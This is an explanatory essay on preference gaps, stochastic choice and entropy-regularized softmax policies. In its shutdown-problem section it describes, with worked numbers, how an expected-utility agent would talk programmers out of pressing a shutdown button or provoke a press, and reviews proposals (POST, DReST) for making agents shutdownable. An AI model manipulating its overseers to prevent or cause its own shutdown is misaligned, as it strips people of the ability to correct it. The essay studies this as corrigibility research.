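# Entropy-regularized policies, random utility models, and whether random choice shows complete preferences or preference gaps

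## What is a preference gap, and why does random choice raise the question?

Economists and decision theorists describe a chooser by its preferences, meaning which of any two options it would rather have. They usually model the chooser as having one ranking of all the options, from best to worst with ties allowed, and taking whichever available option ranks highest. Some choosers do not seem to fit this model, because they take one option today and another tomorrow although the options have not changed. Over many repetitions, the proportion of times they choose each option becomes stable. People choose this way, and many artificial agents are designed to. For example, a softmax policy, a standard way of turning values into actions, gives every action some chance of being chosen and better actions a larger chance.

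One way to understand such a chooser is that it has no ranking between certain options, not even a tie. This is a preference gap, and it is easy to confuse with a tie because the two can look the same in any single choice.

### Two ways to lack a preference

An agent weakly prefers x to y if it ranks x at least as high as y. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, takes weak preference as basic and defines three other relations from it in the standard way. The agent strictly prefers x to y if it weakly prefers x to y but not y to x. It is indifferent between x and y if it weakly prefers each to the other. It has a preference gap between them ("preferential gap" in Thornley's wording) if it weakly prefers neither to the other. From here on, "prefers" means "strictly prefers".

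Most models assume that weak preference is complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, so complete preferences have no gaps. They are transitive if an agent that weakly prefers x to y, and y to z, also weakly prefers x to z. Cailloux and Destercke (2017) observe in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* that work on both people and artificial agents often takes these properties for granted. If both hold and there are finitely many options, a modeller can assign each option a number, with higher numbers for better options and equal numbers for ties. Conversely, a modeller who starts with a utility function has already assumed completeness, since for any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other.

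Suppose a woman has won a week's holiday and can spend it at the coast or in the mountains, and she does not prefer either to the other. The organisers then add a free breakfast to the week at the coast. She prefers the coast with breakfast to the coast without it, so the new offer is a sweetening of the old one, meaning a version that she prefers to the original. If she was indifferent between the coast and the mountains, she will now choose the coast. But she may well be as undecided as before, in which case she had a preference gap rather than indifference. A larger improvement, such as a thousand euros in cash, might still lead her to prefer the coast. She has a preference gap if at least one sweetening leaves her without a preference, whereas if she is indifferent, any sweetening, however small, is enough to give her one.

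The reason is transitivity. If she is indifferent between the plain coast and the mountains, she weakly prefers the plain coast to the mountains. She strictly prefers the coast with breakfast to the plain coast, so she weakly prefers the coast with breakfast to the mountains. If she also weakly preferred the mountains to the coast with breakfast, she would weakly prefer the plain coast to the coast with breakfast, which she does not. So she strictly prefers the coast with breakfast to the mountains.

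The sweetening test requires transitive preferences, including transitive indifference. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), who rely on the test in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, state openly that they assume indifference is transitive, but this assumption is not trivial. Suppose a chooser notices a difference in value only when it is larger than 1, and she has three options worth 0, 0.6 and 1.2. She prefers the option worth 1.2 to the option worth 0, but cannot tell either of them from the one worth 0.6. Her preferences are complete, with indifference wherever she notices no difference. Yet improving an option from 0 to 1.2 does not make her prefer it to the one worth 0.6, so the test wrongly indicates a gap. Anyone who uses the test therefore needs some reason to think that the agent's ties are real and not failures to notice a difference.

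### What a random choice leaves open

A menu is the set of options available in one choice. A stochastic choice function ρ gives, for every menu A and every option x in it, the probability ρ(x, A) that the agent chooses x from A. For each menu, these probabilities add up to one. If the holidaymaker could repeat her choice a hundred times and went to the coast about sixty times, ρ(coast, {coast, mountains}) would be about 0.6.

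That number is compatible with both indifference and a preference gap. Neither definition specifies what an agent does when it has to choose. In either case, a person could toss a coin or take the first option listed out of habit. Repeating the same choice only gives a more precise estimate of the 0.6. To distinguish indifference from a gap, an observer has to change the menu, as the sweetening test does.

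Alternatively, she may have an ordinary preference but express it unreliably. Cailloux and Destercke quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1969 traced people's inconsistent repeated choices to "inherent variability or momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process". They define a preference as an attraction that is stable over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context, so by their definition unstable choices count against completeness. But they concede that a modeller could keep a complete ranking and treat the deviations as random error.

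Their better evidence is that people's answers also shift systematically. In a 1988 study by Tversky and colleagues, people compared a full clean-up of a polluted beach, at $750,000 a year, with a partial clean-up at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% gave answers that favoured the full clean-up. Random error around one fixed ranking does not easily produce a difference that large. The result less clearly supports preference gaps, because a person could have one complete ranking when choosing and another when matching figures.

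### The shutdown theorems

The question of whether random choice expresses a preference gap became practically important in research on the shutdown problem. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied the shutdown problem in a model with three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent maximizes expected utility. Its utility comes from an ordinary goal if the programmers leave the button alone, and from a fixed reward for shutting down if they press it. They proved that the agent will give something up to make a press less likely if this reward is too low, or more likely if it is too high.

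For example, suppose an undisturbed run is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown after a press is worth c. If the agent leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is one half, and its expected utility is 5 + 0.5c. Suppose it can also talk the programmers out of pressing, which lowers the chance to one tenth but takes effort that reduces the value of an undisturbed run to 9. Its expected utility is then 8.1 + 0.1c, which is higher than leaving the button alone whenever c is below 7.75. If it can instead provoke a press with the same effort, raising the chance to nine tenths, its expected utility is 0.9 + 0.9c, which is higher than leaving the button alone whenever c is above 10.25. Between those bounds the agent leaves the button alone, and the less effort manipulation takes, the closer both bounds are to 10.

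Soares and colleagues noted that, in their simple model, a reward for shutdown equal to the best the agent can get without a press removes the incentive both to cause and to prevent a press. But this balance is a case of indifference, and indifference is fragile. If the value of an undisturbed run rises from 10 to 14 while the shutdown reward c stays at 10, talking the programmers out of pressing again gives the agent more (12.7 against 12). A designer could add a correcting term to the utility function that restores the balance every time. Thornley and colleagues object that such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible and so has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely.

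This model implicitly assumes completeness by assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. The role of completeness is easier to see in three theorems that Thornley proved for a wider class of agents. His First Theorem says that under certain conditions, which do not include completeness, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers the outcome in which somebody presses it will try to cause the press. The Second Theorem does assume completeness, and it concerns how often agents have such preferences. If an agent has complete and transitive preferences that do not vary with the menu, and it lacks a preference between x and y, then any option it prefers to x must also be one it prefers to y.

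Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can run for a short or a long time, discovering between zero and five facts, and for a given length it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 pairs of one short and one long run. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent lacks a preference in at most six pairs. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least thirty, it cares which length it gets, and by the First Theorem it then has a reason to interfere with the button. By the Third Theorem, which also assumes completeness, patient agents will give up something now to influence whether the button is pressed later. But Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that results of this kind need substantial further assumptions before they support claims about existential catastrophe.

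### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The Second Theorem does not apply to an agent with preference gaps. Thornley and colleagues therefore propose training agents to have a pattern of incomplete preferences called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is all of an agent's actions and their results up to shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, so that it can do useful work, but none between any two trajectories of different lengths. The training method, DReST, gives less reward for trajectory lengths that the agent has already chosen often, which pushes it to vary the length at random.

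"Preference" here is shorthand for behaviour. An agent prefers x to y if and only if it would choose x over y with certainty, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. One alternative is to count any majority of choices as a preference, in which case the holidaymaker, who chooses the coast 60% of the time, prefers the coast. Thornley and colleagues would say the holidaymaker lacks a preference, and they think this fits how we ordinarily judge people. They also have a practical reason for their definition, because the agent's behaviour matters most in a shutdown problem.

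The certainty reading has odd consequences. On this reading, an agent that picks x over y in 99 cases out of 100 has no preference between them, while an agent that breaks every tie by taking the first option on the list does have a preference. The reading also equates random choice only with a lack of preference, and does not determine whether that lack is indifference or a preference gap.

Suppose there are two short trajectories, s1 and s2, and two long ones, l1 and l2. The agent earns one dollar in s1 and l1, and two dollars in s2 and l2. A POST agent that likes money always chooses s2 over s1 and l2 over l1, but it chooses at random between any short trajectory and any long one.

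At least one of these missing preferences is a gap. If they were all indifference, the agent would be indifferent between l1 and s1, and between s1 and l2. Since indifference is transitive, it would also be indifferent between l1 and l2, but it always takes l2 over l1.

If weak preference is transitive, we can draw the stronger conclusion that there is a gap in all four short–long pairs. If the agent were indifferent between s1 and l1, it would have to prefer l2, a sweetening of l1, to s1, and it does not. The same reasoning applies to the other three pairs, though some require a worse version of an option instead of a better one. These gaps also persist under much larger sweetenings than the holidaymaker's. A thousand euros might have led her to choose the coast, but a POST agent would still choose at random between s1 and a long trajectory in which it earned a million dollars.

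The argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but the premise most open to doubt is that random choice shows a lack of preference. The agent might have a complete ranking of the four trajectories and apply it with some noise, in which case it prefers one of s1 and l2 even though it wavers between them. It might be indifferent between the trajectories in some pairs, although transitivity limits how much this can explain. It might like randomizing, so that the option it ranks highest is a lottery, such as an even chance of s1 and l2, which it prefers to getting either for certain. Its preferences over lotteries could then be complete. Finally, the agent might have a preference gap.

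Choice frequencies do not easily separate these explanations, especially because noise interferes with the sweetening test. Suppose the holidaymaker values the coast and the mountains equally on average, but her mood about the sea varies, so she would choose the coast on 50 days out of 100. Every day, she would rather have breakfast than not. Adding breakfast to the coast holiday changes her choice only on the few days when the two holidays were nearly level, and she now chooses the coast on 52 days. On the certainty reading she still lacks a preference, so an observer who applied the sweetening test would mistake a noisy tie for a preference gap.

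## How does an entropy bonus make a policy choose at random?

We can only guess why the holidaymaker wavers between the coast and the mountains, but we usually know more about an artificial agent, because its designers wrote the rule that makes it choose at random. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, that rule often comes from an entropy bonus, which gives the agent extra reward for spreading its choices over several actions. The result is a softmax policy, which *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) calls the field's default model of stochastic choice.

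Such an agent calculates a numerical value for each action, and for now "better" just means "has a higher calculated value". How an observer should define preference from the resulting choice probabilities is a separate question.

### Why an agent without a bonus has no need to randomize

A state is the situation an agent faces, and an action is something it can do there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so it is a stochastic choice function whose menus are the sets of available actions. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action. Its return is the sum of these rewards, usually with a discount factor γ below one that makes later rewards count for less. The action-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy.

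Suppose an agent faces a single choice between three actions with values 2, 1 and 0. Its expected value is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each action, so it cannot exceed 2. The agent therefore does best by choosing the action worth 2 with certainty. Randomizing could do equally well only if two or more actions tied for the highest value.

The argument also holds for long sequences of choices if the agent observes the full state, meaning everything about the past that affects what happens next. Wherever a policy randomizes, the agent can switch to an action with the highest action-value in that state without lowering its expected return. If it does this in every state, and repeats this until no switch raises a value, the result is a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any other. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse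 reinforcement learning* that such an agent's choices do not vary smoothly with the reward. If the first action is worth 2 and the value of the second rises from 1.99 to 2.01, the agent stops choosing the first action.

The result fails if the agent cannot see the full state. Suppose a robot without memory has to leave one of two rooms. The rooms look identical to it, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. If the robot always goes left, it never gets out of the room with the exit on the right, whereas tossing a coin at every step gets it out of either room after two attempts on average. The robot chooses at random in order to get out, so its random choices don't show that it lacks a preference between being inside and being outside.

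### One choice with a bonus

The entropy of a set of probabilities measures how spread out they are. For probabilities p(a) it is

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

where log is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero if one action has probability one. It is highest if all n actions are equally likely, when it equals log n, or about 1.099 for three actions.

An entropy-regularized objective adds this quantity to the expected value, multiplied by a positive number τ, the temperature. If q(a) is the value of action a, the agent chooses its probabilities to maximize

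Σ p(a) q(a) + τ H(p).

The temperature determines how much expected value the agent will give up for one more unit of entropy.

To find the best probabilities, suppose the agent moves a tiny amount of probability from one action to another. Adding probability to action a changes the objective at the rate q(a) − τ log p(a) − τ. If this rate were higher for one action than for another, the agent could gain by shifting probability towards it. At the optimum the rates must therefore be equal, so there is a constant c such that

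q(a) − τ log p(a) = c for every action a.

No action can have probability zero, because the rate grows without limit as p(a) approaches zero. Solving the equation for p(a) gives p(a) = exp((q(a) − c)/τ). Since the probabilities have to add up to one, c must be

c = τ log Σ exp(q(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all actions b in the menu. Putting this back into the formula for p(a) gives the softmax policy:

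p(a) = exp(q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(q(b)/τ).

The constant c, called the log-sum-exp, is also the value of the menu, meaning the highest score the agent can reach with it. Multiplying both sides of q(a) − τ log p(a) = c by p(a) and summing over all actions gives the agent's score on the left, which is the expected value plus the temperature times the entropy, and leaves c on the right.

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the softmax in a way that also shows how far any other policy falls short of the maximum of the entropy-regularized objective. The shortfall is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's policy to the softmax policy. This divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only if they are the same, so the softmax policy is the only optimum.

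For the values 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The expected value is 1.575 and the entropy is 0.832. Their unrounded values add up to 2.408, the logarithm of 11.107. This sum would be only 2 for an agent that always took the best action, and 2.099 for one that took all three actions equally often.

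The same three actions at other temperatures give the following results.

| Temperature | Probability of the action worth 2 | Of the action worth 1 | Of the action worth 0 | Expected value | Temperature × entropy | Menu value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 | 1.067 | 10.953 | 12.019 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.575 | 0.832 | 2.408 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | 1.99995 | 0.00005 | 2.000005 |

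At a temperature of 10 the bonus outweighs the differences in value, and the agent chooses almost uniformly. At 0.1 it takes the best action in all but about one case in 22,000, and the menu value is almost exactly the value of that action. In general, the menu value lies between the highest action-value and that value plus τ log n. As the temperature approaches zero, the two bounds meet and the softmax policy randomizes only between actions exactly tied for the highest value.

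With an entropy bonus, adding a worse action raises the value of a menu. At a temperature of 1, a menu with only an action worth 2 is itself worth 2. Adding an action worth 1 raises the menu's value to 2.313, and adding another worth 0 raises it to 2.408. The expected value of the chosen action falls from 2 to 1.731 and then to 1.575, because the agent sometimes takes the worse actions. Whether an agent with such an objective really prefers to randomize is a separate question.

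### Many choices in a row

In a longer task, the agent also has to count the entropy of its later choices. In the last step, the value of an action is just its reward. One step earlier, the value of an action is its reward plus the value of the menu to which it leads, and so on back to the start. Writing s for the state, s′ for the next state and r for the reward, we get

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

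V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ).

These two lines make up the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation differs only in that V(s) is the highest action-value in the state, so *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the log-sum-exp as a "soft" maximum. Pitis notes that for tasks without a last step, the soft equation still has exactly one solution if the discount factor γ is below one. An algorithm can find it by starting from any guess and applying the equation repeatedly, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

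The bonus for later choices can change which action has the higher value now. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a room with one action worth 2.2, and the right door leads to a room with three actions worth 2, 1 and 0. The doors bring no reward and there is no discounting. Without a bonus, the agent goes left because 2.2 is more than 2. With a bonus and a temperature of 1, the left room is still worth 2.2, since an agent with only one action has no entropy to gain, but the right room is now worth 2.408. The agent therefore goes right 55% of the time, although it collects an average reward of only 1.575 there.

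Pitis shows that the expected return of the soft-optimal policy falls short of the best possible by at most τ log n/(1 − γ), and that lowering the temperature never reduces that return. With three actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the shortfall is at most about 11, which is large if rewards are around 1 per step and very small if they are around 1,000.

An entropy bonus also gives an agent a reason to prolong an episode, since each further step can add up to τ log n to its score, even if it earns no reward there. Schulman and colleagues found this effect when they trained agents on Atari games, comparing a plain entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from uniform choice. The two differ only by a constant per step, but this greatly affected the results because a positive constant encourages longer episodes. Agents with the bonus did slightly better than a standard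 algorithm, and those with the penalty did worse. So an entropy bonus does not automatically make an agent neutral between short and long trajectories, as a POST agent would have to be.

### Where the bonus comes from

Brian Ziebart developed much of this theory in his 2010 thesis at Carnegie Mellon University to infer people's rewards from their behaviour, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. An earlier method, from 2008, chose the most random distribution over whole trajectories that fitted the demonstrations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that this method went wrong when the environment was itself random, because it counted the environment's entropy as well as the agent's. It could therefore produce policies that headed for unpredictable places. Ziebart replaced the measure with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's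 actions and lets each action depend only on the states up to that point.

He showed that if the reward is a weighted sum of features of states and actions, the softmax policy has the highest causal entropy of all policies that match the demonstrator's average features. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) uses this result to justify modelling experts this way. Here the entropy term keeps the observer from assuming more about the demonstrator than the data support. It does not require the demonstrator to like randomness or to choose at random on purpose.

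Later researchers used the same objective to train agents from scratch. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) used it to train simulated robots, including a humanoid with 21 dimensions of movement. On the humanoid, they compared their algorithm with a deterministic variant that did not maximize entropy, training each five times from different random starting points. The entropy-maximizing version performed much more consistently across runs. The bonus kept the policy from settling too early on one way of moving, which suggests that it mainly served to improve learning.

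Researchers still use the bonus for similar reasons. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, list better numerical stability and more exploration among its advantages. Economists derived the same soft Bellman equation by assuming that agents always take the best action but that their rewards contain random shocks. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) explains this connection. When training language models, developers commonly penalize departures from a reference policy instead of rewarding entropy itself.

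### Four sources of randomness

An entropy term in the objective is only one reason a trained policy might be random. In the two-door example, other common sources of randomness lead to quite different choices. The table uses a temperature of 1 wherever one applies.

| Source of randomness | Value of the left door | Value of the right door | Probability of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy term in the objective | 2.2 | 2.408 | 45% |
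| Entropy term as a training aid | 2.2 | 1.575 | 65% |
| Softmax applied to ordinary learned values | 2.2 | 2 | 55% |
| Epsilon-greedy exploration, with ε = 0.1 | 2.2 | 2 | 95% |

Many algorithms that directly adjust a policy use entropy only as a training aid. At each update they push the policy towards actions that brought high returns and towards more entropy in the current state, but they leave the entropy of later choices out of the return. The value of the right door is then only 1.575, because the agent's random choices behind that door reduce its reward and add no entropy bonus to the return. Schulman and colleagues call this the "naive" version and found, again on Atari games, that a version including later entropy did equally well or perhaps better. Designers might therefore see little difference in performance between two agents that would differ in which door they take more often.

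Designers can also leave entropy out of training and add randomness only when the agent acts. The agent learns values from the ordinary Bellman equation, which gives 2.2 for the left door and 2 for the right, and then samples an action from a softmax over those values. Changing the temperature then affects the sampling but not the learned values.

Epsilon-greedy exploration is cruder. The agent takes the action with the highest value with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all available actions. With ε = 0.1, it would still go left 95% of the time if the right door were worth −100. For actions worth 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033, so an observer cannot tell from the choices which of the two worse actions has the higher value.

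A single agent can combine several of these kinds of randomness. When Schulman and colleagues compared ordinary and soft Q-learning, all their agents explored by the epsilon-greedy rule, including those whose learned values included an entropy bonus. For those agents, the exploration rule produced a different kind of randomness from the one the objective favoured.

These differences affect which preferences we infer from the agents' choices. If we count any majority of choices as a preference, the agent with entropy in its objective prefers the right door and the other three prefer the left. If we count only choices made with certainty, as Thornley and colleagues do, none of the four agents prefers either door. Designers can often remove the randomness after training. Haarnoja and colleagues did this when they tested their robots by always taking the policy's average action, which generally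 brought higher returns. If only choices made with certainty count, such a robot gains preferences without learning anything new when its designers switch off the sampling.

### What softmax choices reveal about rewards

Even an observer who knows that an agent follows a softmax policy cannot work out how large its values are. The policy implies that

log(p(a)/p(b)) = (q(a) − q(b))/τ,

so the probabilities depend only on differences in value divided by the temperature. Values of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1 lead to exactly the same choices as values of 20, 10 and 0 at a temperature of 10. Adding 100 to every value changes nothing either. The same holds over many steps, where multiplying all rewards and the temperature by the same number leaves the policy unchanged. Choices therefore identify only the ratio of the reward scale to the temperature, and Pitis concludes that claims about the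 right temperature are empty until somebody fixes the scale of the rewards.

Haarnoja and colleagues varied the size of the rewards at a fixed temperature and found that the ratio affects learning. With very small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to learn the task. With very large rewards, it learned quickly at first, but then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions because it explored too little.

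With more than one step, even more reward functions fit the same choices. Suppose we lower each reward behind the right door by 1 and add a reward of 1 for going through that door. The values in the room become 1, 0 and −1, so the choice probabilities there stay the same. The menu value falls to 1.408, but the added reward brings it back to 2.408, so the agent also chooses between the doors as before. Cao and colleagues prove this more generally for any given environment, discount factor and temperature. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any numbers assigned to the states, exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal and those numbers the soft values of the states.

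An observer can narrow down the rewards with more information. Cao and colleagues show that seeing the agent act on the same rewards under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the rewards up to an added constant. Kang and colleagues instead assume that the observer already knows the reward of one action in each state. Both results also assume that the temperature is known. If it isn't, the observer still can't distinguish an agent with a lot at stake and a large bonus for randomizing from one with little at stake and a small bonus.

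## Do softmax choice probabilities rank the options completely and transitively?

An observer who knows a softmax agent's values and temperature still needs a rule for turning choice probabilities into preferences. Under the certainty reading, the agent prefers x to y if it always chooses x over y. The majority reading requires it to choose x more than half the time, and the threshold reading requires it to choose x more often than some fixed cutoff between one half and one, such as 90%. For the same softmax policy, the certainty reading gives no preferences, the majority reading gives a complete and transitive ranking, and the threshold reading can rank some pairs of options while leaving others unranked.

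Suppose a delivery robot can take a slow route worth 0, a medium route worth 1.5 or a fast route worth 3, and its temperature is 1. Let p(x, y) be the probability that it chooses x when x and y are the only options. With two options, the softmax formula simplifies to

p(x, y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(x) − v(y))/τ)),

where v(x) is the value of x and τ is the temperature. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) calls this dependence on the difference in value Fechnerian, after the psychologist Gustav Fechner. The robot takes the medium route over the slow one with probability 0.818. It takes the fast route over the medium one with the same probability, since the difference is again 1.5, and the fast route over the slow one with probability 0.953.

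### The certainty reading

On the certainty reading, the robot has no preferences at any temperature above zero, because a softmax policy gives even the slow route some chance. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot takes the medium route over the fast one only about once in 3.3 million choices, but on this reading it still doesn't prefer the fast route. The robot ranks all three routes only when the temperature is exactly zero.

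Thornley and colleagues use the certainty reading, so they could not train their agents by sampling from a softmax over learned values. A POST agent must reliably choose the better of two trajectories of the same length, but learned values settle a finite distance apart, so a softmax would always give the worse trajectory a non-negligible probability. They instead adjusted the policy directly, which allows some probabilities to shrink towards zero.

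Whether the robot is indifferent between all the routes or has preference gaps everywhere depends on how we define weak preference. If we say that it weakly prefers x to y when it at least sometimes chooses x over y, then it weakly prefers every route to every other. It is therefore indifferent between them all, and its preferences are trivially complete and transitive. If we instead say that it weakly prefers x to a different option y only if it always chooses x over y, then it has a gap between every two routes. Both definitions give the same strict preferences, because an agent that always chooses x over y never chooses y over x.

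The sweetening test cannot settle the question because it requires a version of a route that the robot prefers to the original. On the certainty reading, no such version exists, however much we shorten the route.

### The majority reading

The robot chooses x over y more than half the time exactly when x has the higher value. On the majority reading, it therefore prefers the fast route to the medium one and the medium one to the slow one, and changing the temperature doesn't affect this ranking. If two routes have the same value, it takes each half the time, and even a slight improvement to one makes the robot choose it more than half the time. So the robot is indifferent between them and has no preference gaps.

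This result is weaker evidence for complete preferences than it seems, because under the majority reading every agent has complete preferences. On that reading, an agent weakly prefers x to y whenever p(x, y) is at least one half. Since p(x, y) and p(y, x) add up to one, at least one of them is always one half or more. The result therefore cannot show that softmax agents in particular lack preference gaps.

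Random choice does not guarantee transitive majority preferences. In an example from *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* by the economists Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), an agent chooses x over y four times out of five, y over z two times out of three, and z over x two times out of three, so its majority preferences form a cycle. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) takes a violation of transitivity as the null hypothesis, so an observer may conclude that the majority preferences form a ranking only if the data are strong enough to reject that hypothesis. An agent known to follow a softmax policy needs no test, because its majority preferences follow the order of its values.

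The majority reading also fails to account for the size of the majority. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe an agent that chooses in proportion to the weights 20, 19 and 18, which is a softmax policy whose values are the logarithms of those numbers. The agent takes the top option over the bottom one only 53% of the time, yet on the majority reading it strictly ranks all three. They think it may make sense to treat an option as the agent's choice if the agent takes it 99% of the time, but not if it does so 51% of the time.

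### The threshold reading

Let k be the cutoff. The robot chooses x over y with a probability above k if

exp(−(v(x) − v(y))/τ) < (1 − k)/k.

Taking logarithms and multiplying by −τ gives

v(x) − v(y) > τ log(k/(1 − k)).

The agent prefers x to y if x's value exceeds y's by more than a fixed threshold, which grows with both the temperature and the cutoff. With a temperature of 1 and a cutoff of 0.9, the threshold is log 9, or about 2.197. The robot prefers the fast route to the slow one because their values differ by 3, which is above the threshold. It has no preference between the medium route and either of the others because those values differ by only 1.5.

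The majority and certainty readings are the two ends of this family. In 1978, Peter Fishburn proposed counting an option as one of the agent's choices if its probability is at least some fraction λ of the most likely option's. Ok and Tserenjigmid build on his idea. With two options, Fishburn's rule is a threshold reading with a cutoff of 1/(1 + λ), so a λ of one ninth gives a cutoff of 0.9. If λ is 1, the cutoff is one half, which is the majority reading. As λ approaches zero, the cutoff approaches one, which is the certainty reading.

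No cutoff is obviously correct, and the choice matters a great deal for some agents. The agent with circular preferences still has them at a cutoff of 0.6, but at 0.7 only its preference for x over y remains and the circle disappears. A softmax policy's strict preferences, by contrast, are transitive at every cutoff. If x exceeds y and y exceeds z, each by more than the threshold, then x exceeds z by more than twice the threshold.

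The absence of a preference is not transitive here, just as it wasn't for the chooser who notices only differences in value larger than 1. The robot has no preference between slow and medium, or between medium and fast, but it prefers fast to slow. The psychologist Duncan Luce named this structure a semiorder in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). He objected that the usual theory of preference takes indifference to be transitive and so requires people to notice every difference in utility.

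Scott and Suppes (1958) proved in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement* that, for any semiorder on finitely many options, we can give the options numbers so that x ranks above y exactly when x's number exceeds y's by more than 1. If we use those numbers as values and choose a temperature at which the threshold is a value difference of 1, we get a softmax policy with that semiorder. So on the threshold reading, softmax policies over finitely many options can produce every semiorder and only semiorders.

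The robot's preferences are then either complete or transitive, but not both. If we count every pair without a strict preference as a tie, its preferences are complete but not transitive, because it weakly prefers slow to medium and medium to fast, but not slow to fast. If we count those pairs as gaps, its preferences are transitive but incomplete.

The sweetening test, which assumes transitivity, again indicates a gap. Improving the slow route from 0 to 3 does not make the robot prefer it to the medium route, because it is then only 1.5 better, but improving it to 4 does, because it is then 2.5 better.

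Large enough improvements always restore a preference in this way. If the robot has no preference between routes x and y, their values differ by at most the threshold, so raising the value of x by more than twice the threshold makes the robot prefer x to y. With a cutoff of 0.9, the robot chooses a route improved by exactly twice the threshold over the original 81 times out of 82, or 98.8% of the time. If it chooses an improved x over the original x more often than that, it must also prefer the improved x to y.

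### Why one scale cannot produce the two-lengths example

In the two-lengths example, a POST agent always takes s2 over s1 and l2 over l1 but chooses at random between short and long trajectories. No softmax policy with one scale of values and one temperature can have these preferences, whichever cutoff we use.

To see why, suppose each trajectory has a value, and write s1, s2, l1 and l2 for those values. Let t be the threshold. Since the agent prefers s2 to s1 and l2 to l1, both s2 − s1 and l2 − l1 are larger than t, and together they are larger than 2t. But

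(s2 − l1) + (l2 − s1) = (s2 − s1) + (l2 − l1),

so the two differences on the left also add up to more than 2t. At least one of them must be larger than t, which means that the agent prefers s2 to l1 or l2 to s1. Either way, it has a preference between trajectories of different lengths.

For example, suppose the short trajectories s1 and s2 are worth 0 and 3, the long trajectories l1 and l2 are also worth 0 and 3, and the threshold is 2.197. The agent prefers s2 to l1 because their values differ by 3. Adding 1 to the value of both long trajectories reduces that difference to 2, which removes the preference. The agent still prefers l2 to s1, and the difference between them grows from 3 to 4.

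Scott and Suppes include the same restriction among their axioms for semiorders: if x ranks above y, and z ranks above w, then x ranks above w or z ranks above y. Substituting s2, s1, l2 and l1 for x, y, z and w gives the conclusion.

The argument requires only that the probability of choosing an option rises with its advantage in value, so it also covers noise other than softmax. For softmax we can be more precise, because the odds multiply. If the agent takes the better trajectory of each length with odds of 99 to 1, then the odds of s2 against l1 times the odds of l2 against s1 must equal 99 times 99. So in at least one of these two pairs, the agent must take the better-paid trajectory at least 99% of the time. If an observer finds frequencies near one half in both pairs, the agent is not following a softmax over a single scale.

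The agent could still have a single scale, because it could use more than one temperature. Suppose both lengths again offer trajectories worth 0 and 3, and the agent uses a temperature of 0.5 between trajectories of the same length and 10 between trajectories of different lengths. It then picks the better of two trajectories 99.8% of the time when their lengths match, but at most about 57% of the time when they differ. With a cutoff of 0.9, it has exactly the preferences in the two-lengths example.

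Very large improvements would distinguish such an agent from a POST agent. At a temperature of 10 and a cutoff of 0.9, the threshold for a preference between trajectories of different lengths is about 22, so the agent would prefer a long trajectory worth 30 to a short one worth 3. A POST agent would still choose between them at random.

### Three strengths of stochastic transitivity

We can also ask how transitive the choice probabilities themselves are, without fixing a cutoff. Suppose an agent chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. Economists and psychologists distinguish three conditions on how often it must then choose x over z:

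- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(x, z) to be at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires p(x, z) to be at least as large as the smaller of p(x, y) and p(y, z).
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(x, z) to be at least as large as the larger of p(x, y) and p(y, z).

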